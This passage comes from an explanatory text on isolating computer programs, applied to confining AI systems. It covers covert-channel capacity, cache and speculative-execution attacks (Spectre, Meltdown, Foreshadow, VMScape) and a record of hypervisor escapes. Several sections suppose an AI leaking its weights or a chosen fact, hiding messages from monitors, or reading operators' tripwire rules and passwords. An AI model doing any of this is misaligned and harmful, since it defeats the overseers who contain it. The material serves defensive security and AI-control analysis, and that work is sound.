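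Gray tried to calculate the true capacity and failed, as Hu had before him. The effect of each signal depends on when the receiver's last tick came, so the calculation has to treat whole sequences of signals together. A tenth of a second contains 100 one-millisecond signals, and therefore $2^{100}$ possible sequences, far too many to optimise over. In a further paper, *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, Gray (1993) noted that the capacity depends on what one assumes about the system's environment. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, used a model to predict a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second with the VAX kernel's 20-millisecond average. Although this figure was not measured on the machine, it is fifty times the Orange Book's acceptable rate. Trostle suggested redesigning the scheduler, the part of the system that decides which program runs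 next, to close or reduce such channels.

Fuzzy time took only 5–6% of the processor's capacity in Digital's tests, but Gray noted other drawbacks. Programs had no accurate clock, which ruled out some real-time uses, and every request to a disk or terminal had to wait for a tick on the way out and another on the way back. The technique also used so many random numbers that the designers settled for lower-quality ones, and an attacker who could predict them could reconstruct the fuzzy clock.

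His alternative was to switch the bus at random between a secure mode, in which each processor keeps to its own share of the bus, and a faster, ordinary mode. The advantage of this method is that an analyst can calculate how much the channel can carry. If the bus ran at 100 ticks a second and spent one tick in a hundred in the ordinary mode, a sender limited to one yes-or-no signal per tick could leak at most one bit per second. Staying in the secure mode permanently would close the channel, but it would waste idle capacity, as Lipner's proposals did.

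Digital cancelled the hypervisor in 1990, before customers could buy it. The reasons were mainly commercial, and nobody had broken the product. The company expected few buyers, and American export controls on such systems reduced the market further. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) revived the idea of fuzzy time for a modern hypervisor, to stop one cloud customer's virtual machine from spying on another's through the processor's caches.

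### Large files and small secrets

A limit on capacity protects large secrets well but does little to protect small ones. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, might fill a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to leak that file, a 256-bit encryption key, and the payroll of 200 salaries at 17 bits each.

| Rate in bits per second | 256-bit key | Payroll | 1-terabyte file of weights |
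|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Orange Book: record its use) | 43 minutes | 9 hours | 2.5 million years |
| 1 (Orange Book: acceptable below this) | 4 minutes | 57 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 (Orange Book: high above this) | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 (VAX bus without fuzzy time) | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds | 250 years |

Leaking the weights would have taken centuries even over the uncorrected VAX bus. But a thief who already had an encrypted copy would need only the key, which could leak in a few minutes through a channel that the Orange Book accepts.

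In the 1990s, Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory objected to using capacity as the only measure of a covert channel. Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be misleading for short messages. If the first bit takes one second to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on, the channel's average rate falls towards zero. Its capacity is therefore zero, yet it delivers the first eight bits in just over four minutes. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion", under which the designer also states how long a message the system may leak, in how much time and how accurately.

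Proctor and Neumann went further and rejected slow channels for nearly all classified systems. They argued that a low bandwidth only makes a spy wait longer than a legitimate user, though they allowed exceptions, such as battlefield data that will no longer be secret by the time it leaks. They wanted to remove the channels by giving each classification level its own processors and connecting these through specially designed disks and network units. Millen recalled their idea for a shared disk server with no covert channels, which nobody built. He suspected that sponsors preferred the "comforting cliche" that it was impossible.

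Separate processors are a more realistic option for an AI box than they were for a military computer with dozens of users. An AI on its own machine has no other user's program to signal to through the bus or the disk arm. It still has its permitted channels, and some AI developers now limit the rate of these as well. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun restricting the bandwidth of outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its models' weights. The limit is meant to make theft slow enough for staff to notice and stop. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, and three months at one megabit per second.

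These limits are about a million times looser than the Orange Book's, and they protect the weights only because the file is so large. A thief who accepts a somewhat worse model could compress the weights, perhaps to a quarter of their size, and so cut the time needed to steal them from three months to about three weeks. A limit is also hard to apply to the answers a model sends its users. If a company's models produce a trillion words a day, at about six bytes each, their permitted output is six terabytes a day. Someone who could hide stolen data in 1% of that output and collect the pieces could extract a terabyte in 17 days. The model would first need access to its own weights, which it does not normally have, so the limit is most useful when applied to data leaving the machines that store them.

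### When the sender chooses what to leak

The case for protecting weights this way depends on the harm being spread over a great many bits. Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement problem concerns secrets for which a few bits can do serious harm, because a strategic sender can use them to leak the most damaging fact. He allows three exceptions, but none is easy to rely on.

The exception for non-strategic senders covers fewer programs than it seems to. Schroeder de Witt argues that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a damaging fact, such as a credit score, over an arbitrary fragment of the record. That is true of a program that leaks by accident, but the stranger who wrote the tax program could have programmed it in advance to check whether the firm can meet its payroll and send the answer. Proctor and Neumann warned in 1992 that leaking one crucial yes-or-no answer can be enough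 to compromise a system. An AI can also choose what to send after it has read the data, so it can send a fact whose importance no programmer foresaw.

Another exception covers parties that lack the shared knowledge to pick the same fact. However, Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models reliably converged on the same conventions without discussing them. He adds that, in preliminary work, success seemed to depend on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. Two copies of one model would have more in common than almost any other pair, so developers should be cautious about relying on this exception when both ends of a channel run the same model.

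He also argues that an outside observer who cannot rerun the agents' training cannot predict their conventions. A developer, however, has the model and could ask another copy which fact it would send. The copy might not answer honestly, and the test would miss conventions that the agents had formed since their training.

The third exception can be checked with the formula for $H(p)$, which also gives the information in a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability $p$. If the firm is as likely to default on its loan as not, the answer to whether it will default contains one bit. The channel would have to stay below 0.00028 bits per second to keep a program from leaking that bit during an hour's run, which is 1/360 of the rate at which recording starts under the Orange Book. If defaults happen 2% of the time, the answer contains 0.14 bits.

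Even a channel below this threshold can do harm, because a receiver can act on a good guess. Suppose a noisy channel carries nine-tenths of a bit about the loan, just under the one bit that the exception requires. The receiver can be right almost 99% of the time. With a tenth of a bit, it can be right 68% of the time instead of 50%. This exception is too generous as a safety condition. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the harmful fact, and this stricter condition is the one to use.

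A keeper might instead try to detect the hidden message. Schroeder de Witt lists published schemes for steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material, that a monitor with realistic computing power cannot detect by reading the output alone. The schemes need suitable conditions, such as enough unpredictability in the text, and some also need a secret key or a good model of how the sender writes. None has a principled guarantee of working against a monitor that alters the messages, so keepers could paraphrase an AI's answers before releasing them. But a message that depends on the meaning of the text can survive a paraphrase, and he reports that even simple paraphrasing made the output significantly less useful.

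He expects more capable AI to make the problem worse on balance, although the monitors will improve too. Better monitors mostly help to find channels and reduce their capacity, and he argues that a small remaining capacity may be enough. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured how the improvements in AI and in monitoring compare. In making it, he considers only monitoring and capacity reduction as defences, although he also recommends designing systems so that an undetected message cannot cause unacceptable harm. One way to do this is to limit the data the program can access. The tax program needs the salaries but not the firm's loan documents, so if the owner leaves those documents out of the file, the program cannot leak their contents, whatever the channel's capacity.

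## Side channels in shared processors

If the owner leaves the loan documents out of the payroll file, another program on the same computer may still have them open. The page tables stop the tax program from reading that program's memory. But the two programs share a processor, which saves time by keeping copies of recently used data and by predicting what each program will do next. One program can learn something about the other from these copies and predictions. In 2018, researchers showed that a program could also use them to read memory it wasn't allowed to access.

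### Timing a shared cache

A processor can wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid most of these waits, it keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A chip usually has several cores, each able to run its own program. Each core has its own caches, and all the cores typically share a larger one, the last-level cache. The shared cache still holds far less than main memory, so new data keep replacing old data. A program that reads a lot of memory therefore slows the other programs sharing the cache, which have to fetch their own data from main memory again.

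A program can use this slowdown to spy on a neighbour. It fills the cache with its own data, lets the neighbour run for a moment, then reads its data again and times each read. A slow read suggests that the neighbour has pushed that data out of the cache. Data from any given memory address can go into only a small part of the cache, so the pattern of slow reads narrows down which addresses the neighbour used. Encryption programs are at particular risk because some look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key. The spying program reads only its own memory, so it breaks none of the kernel's rules.

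This method, known as Prime+Probe, also works as a covert channel if the neighbour signals deliberately, reading a lot of memory to send a one and very little to send a zero. A cooperating sender can make the signal strong and repeat anything that gets lost, whereas a spy can use only the traces the victim leaves. The rate of a covert channel is therefore a poor guide to how fast an attacker could spy on an unwitting victim.

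### Covert channels in Amazon's cloud

Cloud companies often run several customers' virtual machines on one physical machine. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could get onto the same machine as a chosen Amazon cloud customer, and what the attacker could learn there.

In each trial, the team started one "victim" virtual machine of their own, waited five minutes and started 20 more. In 12 of 30 trials, at least one of the 20 ran on the same physical machine as the victim. Small virtual machines cost 10 cents an hour, so an attempt cost about two dollars. The team also got virtual machines onto the same physical machines as demonstration servers that two companies ran on Amazon's cloud. Later attempts on one of these companies failed, and the team thought this was because the physical machine was full.

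They then built three covert channels. The cache channel carried 0.2 bits per second, the memory bus channel 0.006, and the disk channel 0.0005, or one bit every 33 minutes. They did not try to speed up the last two. In the cache channel, the sender disturbed one half of the cache or the other, and the receiver compared their speeds. Other customers' programs tended to slow both halves equally, so the comparison cancelled much of the noise from those programs.

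Ristenpart and colleagues had less success with spying. Their measurements rose with the traffic to a neighbouring web server, so they could tell when it was busy. On a similar machine in their laboratory, they looked for the small burst of activity when somebody typed a letter, since the timing of keystrokes can help an attacker guess a password. They recovered no encryption keys. Fine measurements were harder because Amazon's hypervisor moved virtual machines from core to core and the load from other customers was unknown.

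All three channels were slower than the one bit per second that the Orange Book accepts, and many people concluded that covert channels could do little harm in a cloud. Wu, Xu and Wang challenged this view in 2012 in *Whispers in the Hyper-space*. They argued that the cache was a poor medium because the sender and receiver had to take strict turns, and any program that ran in between could wipe out the signal. Other researchers had earlier found that adding one moderately busy virtual machine raised the error rate from about 1% to 20–30%.

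They used the memory bus instead. Some instructions have to update memory in a single indivisible step, and in certain cases the processor ensures this by holding up memory access across the whole machine. A sender that keeps causing such cases slows every other program, even one on a different physical processor. In the laboratory, the channel carried 747 bits per second with 0.09% of the bits wrong, even though the server there was a generation newer than Amazon's and no longer had a single shared memory bus.

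On Amazon's cloud, the channel carried 343 bits per second until the hypervisor throttled the two virtual machines for using too much processor time. Errors then became too frequent to correct. Wu and colleagues slowed the signal and added more error correction, after which the channel carried about 108 bits per second with a 0.75% error rate. At that speed, it could carry more than a megabyte a day.

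*Hello from the Other Side*, a 2017 paper by Maurice, Weber and colleagues, dealt with noise in the cache channel. The most damaging errors occur when the hypervisor pauses one of the two programs. A paused receiver misses bits, and if the sender is paused, the receiver records zeros that nobody sent. One missing or extra bit shifts everything after it, which ordinary error-correcting codes cannot repair. The receiver therefore requests each short block by number and uses a count of the block's zeros to detect extra zeros. A standard error-correcting code, which takes up 10% of each packet, then repairs the remaining errors.

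This channel sent a nine-megabyte image between two of Amazon's virtual machines at 45 kilobytes per second without an error. It still carried 34 kilobytes per second when a third virtual machine was running at full load. If a load that heavy started early, the channel failed because the two programs could not agree on which parts of the cache to use. The finished channel was reliable enough to carry SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer, which fails if even a few bits are wrong.

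The table compares the best sustained rate that each team achieved on Amazon's cloud.

| Study | Shared component | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 1-terabyte file of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Cache | 0.2 | 21 minutes | 1.3 million years |
| Wu and colleagues | Memory bus | 108 | 2 seconds | 2,300 years |
| Maurice and colleagues | Last-level cache | 362,000 | Under a millisecond | 8 months |

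The rate rose by a factor of almost two million in eight years. Newer processors may explain part of the increase, but much of it came from choosing a better component and handling errors properly. The 2009 figures, like those from Digital's test of fuzzy time, were lower bounds, so anyone who treated them as the maximum greatly underestimated how much a cloud could leak.

### Reading memory through discarded work

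In these studies, a program could learn only what a partner sent it or what a neighbour's activity happened to reveal. The attacks published in 2018 were much more powerful because they let a program choose what to read.

Spectre attacks exploit speculative execution, in which a processor does work before it knows whether the work is needed. Programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on some value. If that value has yet to arrive from memory, the processor guesses which way the branch will go, saves a checkpoint and carries on. If the guess is right, this saves time. If it is wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to the checkpoint, which restores the program's values. But any data that the discarded instructions fetched stay in the cache, where a program can detect them by timing memory reads. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) write in *Spectre Attacks*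 that people had assumed these wrong guesses had no implications for security.

The Spectre attack makes another program leak its own secrets. Suppose a firm's loan software looks up list entries on request, after checking that the requested entry exists. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will pass. If a request then points beyond the end of the list, the processor may read whatever is stored there before the check has finished. If the software then uses that secret value in a second lookup, the lookup leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the value. The check then fails and the software rejects the request, but the trace remains.

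The loan software in this example has no bug. Kocher and colleagues used the technique to read the whole memory of a test program, and a version written in JavaScript, the language of web pages, read data from the browser running it. The attack worked on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm.

Meltdown, which became public at the same time, reads the kernel's memory directly. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's page table and mark it as off limits, so the processor raised an error if a program tried to read it. On the affected Intel processors, however, the program's next instructions could use the value to leave a trace in the cache before the error took effect. The kernel's area typically included all of the machine's physical memory, so a program could read other programs' data too. *Meltdown* (2018) reports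 reading kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second. At that speed, a program could copy eight gigabytes in about four and a half hours.

The attack assumes a "completely bug-free operating system". The page table's rules were correct, but the processor enforced them too late. A perfect kernel would not have stopped the attack, because the failure was in the hardware.

*Meltdown and Spectre*, the website where the researchers announced both attacks, describes almost every Intel processor since 1995 as potentially affected by Meltdown. The researchers had tested it successfully on designs released as early as 2011. Processors with the flaw had therefore been sold for at least six years, and perhaps for more than twenty. Meltdown exposed clouds that relied on containers, because their customers shared a kernel. It also exposed clouds that used an older form of virtualization, in which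 the Xen hypervisor ran guests without full hardware support.

Three teams discovered Meltdown and two people discovered Spectre, all independently. Both flaws had gone unreported for years, so the near-simultaneous discoveries suggest that they were not especially hard to find once researchers knew what kind of flaw to look for. The answer on the Meltdown and Spectre website to whether anyone had already used them was "We don't know", because the attacks leave no trace in ordinary logs. An adversary who discovered Meltdown in 2012 could have used it for five years without alerting anyone.

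### Fixes and further attacks

A software change to Linux called KAISER stopped Meltdown by removing almost all of the kernel's memory from each program's page table, which left the processor no valid address to read. Tests in *Meltdown* confirmed that the leak stopped. KAISER does not stop Spectre, because Spectre makes the victim program read memory that it is allowed to read.

No single fix stops Spectre. Programmers can block known patterns in particular programs, and processor makers can limit some kinds of prediction. Kocher and colleagues argued that a sound solution would need new processor designs and a clearer specification of what a processor may reveal about its internal state. Researchers kept finding variants. In July 2018, *Speculative Buffer Overflows* extended the original attack from reads to writes by making the processor write outside a permitted area before the check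 had finished. The paper classed this as a minor variant because it exploited the same kind of guess as the original attack.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, August 2018) described an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves, which are protected areas of memory whose contents should remain secret even if an attacker controls the operating system. The researchers read entire enclaves and extracted the key that a machine uses to prove to outsiders that its enclave is genuine. With that key, they produced false proof that code was running in an enclave when it was running unprotected. The attack did not depend on any flaw in the enclave's own code.

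While investigating Foreshadow, Intel found two related attacks, which it called L1 Terminal Fault. *Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) analysed them further. The attacks could expose any data in a core's first-level cache, including data from the kernel, the hypervisor or another customer's virtual machine. The flaw was again in the processor. When a page-table entry was marked as absent, the processor could still use the address in that entry to look in the cache before it reported the error. The fixes for Meltdown and Spectre did not stop these attacks, so operating system and hypervisor makers had to issue updates, and Intel had to update its processors' microcode, the built-in instructions that control them.

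A year later, *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) described an attack on the store buffer, a part of the processor that holds data on its way to memory and that earlier attacks had not explored. An ordinary program could recover data that the kernel had recently written and find out where in memory the kernel was. Operating systems randomize that location to hinder attackers who have found a kernel bug and need the address to exploit it, so leaking the location can help a program escape.

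Researchers have continued to find such attacks on processors with built-in defences. In September 2025, a team at ETH Zurich announced VMScape, which exploits the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses where a program will go next. Earlier defences had not fully separated a guest's predictions from those of ordinary programs on the host. A malicious guest could therefore influence the predictions made for QEMU, the host program that simulates the guest's disks and other devices. Linux Journal's *VMScape* reports that the attack worked on a default installation of QEMU and KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

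The researchers report, in a summary reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives on CPUs* (2025), that the weaknesses affect all five generations of AMD's Zen processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. The oldest of these designs went on sale in 2017. On a Zen 4 machine, the guest read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second, about a fifteen-thousandth of Meltdown's top speed. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and the researchers did expose disk encryption keys. The attacker would first have to find the key in memory, which could take much longer than the second needed to read it.

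The fix clears the branch predictor when control passes from the guest to QEMU. Linux Adictos' blog post *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical performance loss at about 1%. Intel announced in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing defences on its processors could deal with the problem and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them.

The record gives some support to both optimism and pessimism about isolation. Researchers reported these flaws privately, manufacturers responded, and at least some of the repairs had little effect on performance. VMScape leaked data far more slowly than Meltdown and worked on fewer processor designs. But each repair addressed a known path, and nobody had a complete list of the paths. Lampson had the same worry about covert channels in 1973. The record also includes only the flaws that someone chose to publish.

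### Clearing, dividing and separating hardware

Designers can also try to stop programs from sharing hardware, rather than repairing one path at a time. The mildest version is to clear the caches and predictors whenever a core switches from one program to another. This works if the programs take turns on the core, but not if they run at the same time on different cores, as they did in the channel that Maurice and colleagues built. Clearing a cache also slows the next program, which has to fetch its data again. Designers can clear only the parts they know might leak, and researchers had not explored the store buffer as a source of leaks before Fallout.

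Giving each program its own core removes the need to take turns. Cloud companies also commonly switch off hyper-threading, which runs two programs on one core at once, so they share its smallest and fastest caches. In an early experiment without virtual machines, a covert channel through such a cache reached an estimated 400 kilobytes per second. Even with both measures, programs on separate cores share the last-level cache and the path to memory.

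Processor designers have proposed dividing the shared cache among programs, or randomizing where data is stored in it so that a spy cannot interpret the pattern. Both approaches need new hardware, which is expensive and takes years to reach customers. Dividing the cache also leaves each program with less space, even when other programs are not using theirs. Neither approach closes the channel through the memory bus. Wu and colleagues point out that their sender hardly affects the cache, so monitoring the cache for suspicious activity would not detect it.

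Programs can share the path to memory by taking turns. In one proposal, the memory controller serves one program at a time, for a fixed turn of perhaps 96 nanoseconds. The length of a turn cannot depend on demand, because a program could then signal by changing its demand. If a program has nothing to fetch, its turn goes unused, as in Gray's secure mode for the VAX bus.

A hypervisor could also watch for the signal instead of preventing it. Processors can count how often a program holds up the memory bus, and reading the counter would add little overhead. Wu and colleagues suggest moving any suspicious virtual machine to a physical machine of its own. Since this would not harm an innocent customer, the detection threshold can be low, even if it causes false alarms. A patient sender could still stay below the threshold by signaling rarely, but this would make the channel slower.

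The most thorough remedy is a separate machine for each customer, which Ristenpart and colleagues recommended in 2009. They reasoned that a customer who rents one type of virtual machine should have to pay for at most one machine's worth of unused capacity. In January 2012, however, Amazon charged 23.5% more per hour for an unshared virtual machine, plus a fee of $10 an hour for each region, according to Wu and colleagues. A customer with 20 small virtual machines would have paid 6.12 times more than for shared ones. Most of this was the fixed fee, so a large customer would have paid a much smaller premium.

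Giving a customer a separate machine removes every channel that depends on sharing a machine with other customers. It does not protect the customer's own programs from one another, and a guest alone on the machine can still attack the host, as in VMScape. Separate machines may also share hardware elsewhere on a network. Researchers have sent messages between two machines that could both read a third machine's memory over a fast network. The receiver detected the sender's requests by timing its own.

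This remedy is easier for an AI developer than for most cloud customers, because the developer often controls whole machines already. If an AI can run its own code on a machine with no other customers, the most valuable secrets within reach are probably those of its operators. They might include the password for a monitoring system, the key to an encrypted log or the rules that decide when a tripwire shuts the AI down. A program that could read these would know what to avoid, and might be able to log in as an operator without exploiting another flaw. The operators can prevent this by running the monitor on a different machine and never loading its keys into the memory of the machine that runs the AI's code.

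## Virtual machines and the record of escapes from them

The attacks on shared processors mostly let a program read data it should not have access to. An escape through a flaw in the hypervisor is more serious, because the escaped guest may gain control of every other guest on the host. Every company that rents out virtual machines takes this risk, since its customers choose what code to run.

### How a hypervisor keeps guests apart

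A guest's kernel is written to control a whole computer. It sets timers, changes how memory is arranged and drives the disks, which on a shared machine would disrupt everyone else. The hypervisor therefore gives it less privilege than a kernel normally has. Most of its instructions still run directly on the processor at full speed. When the kernel issues an instruction reserved for the hypervisor, the processor "traps", suspending the guest and switching to the hypervisor, which applies the instruction to the simulated machine. If the guest's kernel switches off its computer, for example, the hypervisor ends that virtual machine and the real computer keeps running.

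Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg showed in 1974 that this method is sure to work if every instruction that could reveal or change the state of the real machine traps when a guest executes it. PC processors did not meet this condition for decades, because some of these instructions behaved differently at low privilege instead of trapping. Hypervisors for PCs had to rewrite the guest's code as it ran, or require a modified guest kernel, until Intel and AMD added a special mode for guests in the mid-2000s.

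A second layer of page tables separates the guests' memory. Suppose the tax program runs in a guest and reads from its page 5. The guest's own page table translates this to page 12 of the memory that the guest's kernel manages. The hypervisor's table then translates the guest's page 12 to page 90,312 of the real machine. The guest's kernel can write anything in its own table, but it cannot reach a page that the hypervisor's table leaves out.

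Modern processors do both translations in hardware. On older ones, the hypervisor kept a "shadow" page table that combined the two. It had to intercept every change a guest made to its own table and update the shadow table to match (Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee, *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, 2013). Linux's KVM still contains code for this.

Guests also need disks, network cards and screens. Since they have to share the real ones, software on the host imitates a set for each guest. With KVM, an ordinary host program such as QEMU usually imitates most of these devices.

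### A disk request from guest to host

When the tax program saves its results, the request passes through several layers:

1. The program makes a system call to the guest's kernel.
2. The kernel's disk driver writes a request in the guest's memory. The request gives the position on the disk, the amount of data and the address where the data can be found.
3. The driver notifies the disk by writing to one of its control registers. The register does not really exist, so the processor traps and KVM takes over.
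4. KVM hands the matter to QEMU, which reads the request, fetches the data and asks the host's kernel to write it to the file that serves as the guest's disk.
5. The host's kernel operates the real disk, and QEMU signals to the guest that the request is complete.

In the fourth step, trusted code handles input that may be hostile. If an attacker controls the guest's kernel, every number in the request can be false. QEMU has to check that the position is within the guest's disk and that the data are within the guest's memory. It also has to copy the request before checking it, or the guest could change the numbers after the check. If the guest resets the disk halfway through, QEMU must discard everything that still refers to the unfinished request. A mistake in any of these steps could let the guest corrupt QEMU's memory and take over the QEMU process on the host.

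According to Perez-Botero and colleagues, code that handles trapped instructions works with fixed-size fields that the processor manuals specify closely, so its flaws rarely do more than cause a crash. QEMU has to keep track of much more complicated data, and it emulates many kinds of device and several models of each.

A program without administrative rights in the guest usually cannot send such requests itself. *Breaking Turtles All the Way Down*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, lists ten of the devices that VMware's ESXi hypervisor imitates, all of which require root access (full administrative rights) in the guest to open. So the tax program would first have to defeat the guest's kernel.

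### Why an extra layer might help

Stuart Madnick and John Donovan made this the basis of an argument for virtual machines in 1973. A hostile program needs one flaw in the guest's operating system and another in the hypervisor. If the chance of finding the first is $p_o$, the chance of finding the second is $p_h$, and the two are independent, then the chance of a breach is

$$P = p_o \times p_h.$$

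Multiplying chances of one in ten and one in a hundred gives one in a thousand. Madnick and Donovan also expected a hypervisor to have fewer flaws than an operating system, because it is smaller and does less.

The multiplication is correct, but its assumptions often fail. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* points out that a customer who rents a virtual machine normally has root access from the start. In that case $p_o$ is 1, and only the hypervisor provides protection. Breaking the guest's kernel and breaking the hypervisor are also unlikely to be independent, since the same skills help with both. If everyone who can break the hypervisor can also break the guest's kernel, the kernel adds no protection, and the chance of a breach in the example is one in a hundred.

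Hypervisors are also larger than Madnick and Donovan hoped. Perez-Botero and colleagues put them at 100,000 lines of code or more. KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so its trusted computing base includes the rest of the kernel.

Designers have since added a layer of defense on the host's side. ESXi runs most of its imitated devices in a process called VMX, and a sandbox limits which files, connections and system calls that process can use. Amazon's Firecracker, a small replacement for QEMU, comes with a "jailer" that restricts it in a similar way. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a bulletin announcing a flaw in the jailer, describes it as "a second line of defense" for cases where a user escapes from the virtual machine.

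In November 2026, VMware's owner, Broadcom, announced a flaw in an emulated USB controller that ESXi shares with two VMware desktop products. PCQuest's *VMware's 23 security flaws reveal the cost of centralised infrastructure* reports that on the desktop products, an administrator of a virtual machine could use the flaw to compromise the whole computer. On ESXi, the sandbox would contain the same attack.

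### Escapes from 1976 to 2018

The table lists the main published escapes and tests by the year they became public. "Undetected" is the time from when the faulty code entered the product until somebody reported it.

| Year | Product | Part that failed | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | IBM VM/370 | Mostly input and output | Not known |
| 2007 | Several hypervisors and emulators | Imitated devices and instructions | Varied |
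| 2009 | VMware Workstation (Cloudburst) | Imitated graphics card | Not known |
| 2011 | KVM with QEMU (Virtunoid) | Unplugging of imitated devices | Not known |
| 2015 | QEMU (VENOM) | Imitated floppy disk controller | 11 years |
| 2015 | Xen | Checks on guests' page tables | 7 years |
| 2018 | VMware ESXi | Imitated network card, then the sandbox's rules | Not known |
| 2021 | KVM on AMD processors | Support for nested virtual machines | 5 months |
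| 2025 | VMware ESXi, in real attacks | Guest–host communication interface, then the sandbox | Not known |
| July 2026 | KVM (Januscape) | Shadow page tables | 16 years |
| October 2026 | Linux hosts running KVM (PwnEscape) | Host's network code | 18 years |
| November 2026 | KVM on AMD processors | Support for nested virtual machines | Almost 4 years |

VM/370 gave each user of an IBM mainframe their own virtual machine. *Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976) describes how a team searched VM/370 for design flaws. Most of the weaknesses they found involved input and output. The parts with the simplest design resisted the team best, which supports Madnick and Donovan's preference for small hypervisors.

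Thirty years later, Tavis Ormandy of Google tested a range of virtual machine products by feeding them random instructions and sending random data to their imitated devices. None withstood the tests, and some of the flaws would have allowed an escape. His method required little knowledge of how each product worked, so the flaws were not hard to find.

Cloudburst, presented by Kostya Kortchinsky in 2009, was a complete working escape. VMware's emulated graphics card did not properly check the limits of a guest's drawing commands, so a guest could read and write host memory outside the area set aside for its screen. Two years later, Virtunoid exploited the fact that QEMU would unplug any emulated device on request. Perez-Botero and colleagues explain that some devices did not support unplugging and left data behind in memory, which an attacker could take over.

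VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's floppy disk controller, attracted wide attention in 2015 because many products had copied the controller. Zhao and colleagues play down the attack because it had strict preconditions, as the cloud provider would have to support a drive that hardly anyone used. But CrowdStrike, which reported the flaw, warned that disabling the drive was not always enough, because an unrelated bug in QEMU and Xen left the controller's code active.

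The Xen flaw of the same year was in the handling of page tables, not devices. Some Xen guests ran a modified kernel that requested page table changes from the hypervisor. Xen failed to block one kind of forbidden change, so a guest's kernel could gain write access to its own page tables and, through them, to all of the host's memory. All guests with this type of kernel, and no others, could exploit the flaw.

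Zhao and colleagues gave the first public demonstration of an escape from ESXi, using flaws from 2018. Their attack required existing control of the guest's kernel and a guest with VMware's recommended virtual network card. One flaw in the virtual card revealed the randomized location of the host process's data. Another let them run their own code in that process. ESXi's sandbox still stopped them from starting programs, but they escaped it through a mistake in its rules.

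### Nested virtual machines and old code

In 2021, Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero targeted KVM itself. Most published attacks on KVM hosts had gone through QEMU, which a provider can replace or confine. KVM runs in the host's kernel, where no sandbox can contain it, so a guest that takes it over controls the whole machine.

Wilhelm looked at nested virtualization, which lets a guest act as a hypervisor and run its own guests. To support this, KVM must imitate the processor's support for virtual machines and keep three layers consistent. On AMD processors, KVM checked an inner guest's settings while they were still in the outer guest's memory and copied them afterwards, so the outer guest could change them in between. This left KVM with the wrong record of which layer it was running, and it kept using a piece of memory for permission checks after freeing it for other uses.

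The attack needed an AMD host with nested virtualization, which KVM enabled by default. It also needed a recent kernel, because the update that made the flaw exploitable was only about five months old. Wilhelm therefore expected most real systems to be safe. Turning the flaw into a full escape took him several weeks.

In March 2025, Broadcom announced three flaws in ESXi and said it had signs that attackers had used them. These were the first escapes on this list known to have been used in real attacks. The attackers needed administrative rights in a guest. One flaw, in the interface that guests and host use to exchange messages, let them run code in the VMX process, and another let them escape that process's sandbox. Their chain of exploits was much like the one Zhao and colleagues assembled.

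Researchers found more flaws in these components after the earlier ones were repaired. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMCI Integer Underflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) describes one, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own, in the message interface. Other 2026 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative describe two more in the network card that Zhao and colleagues had attacked. Exploiting any of the three requires high privileges in the guest.

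Januscape, a bug that Hyunwoo Kim disclosed in July 2026, was in KVM's shadow page table code. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, a security specialist explains that the bug had gone unnoticed since 2010 because few people reviewed that code. Most systems let the processor do both translations and never run the code. Nested virtualization still needs it, because the processor's two layers of tables are not enough for three layers of machine.

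To exploit the Januscape vulnerability, an attacker needed root access in the guest and a host that allowed nested virtualization. Arnold (2026) states in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that customers of a cloud provider that does not allow nested virtualization were unaffected. The exploit Kim published only crashes the host. Arnold mentions reports of a full escape but does not confirm them.

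Kim found other flaws in KVM that year. *Januscape*, a post on the personal blog nobell.fr, describes ITScape, from June, as the first escape from KVM on Arm processors, made through the code that imitates the interrupt controller. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes a third flaw, Zapscape, which again affected KVM on PC processors.

### A flaw in the host's network code

PwnEscape showed how far the trusted computing base extends beyond the hypervisor. The flaw was in the ordinary Linux packet-handling code that a host uses to forward its guests' traffic. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at pwn.ai, found it with the help of an AI model.

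Each packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the recipient detect accidental damage. To save work, a guest can leave the host to calculate the checksum and include a note of where in the packet to put it. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the host did not check this note carefully enough. The host could check the packet's header, overwrite part of it, and then rely on the altered version. It would then treat the packet as longer than it was and send back neighbouring memory along with it.

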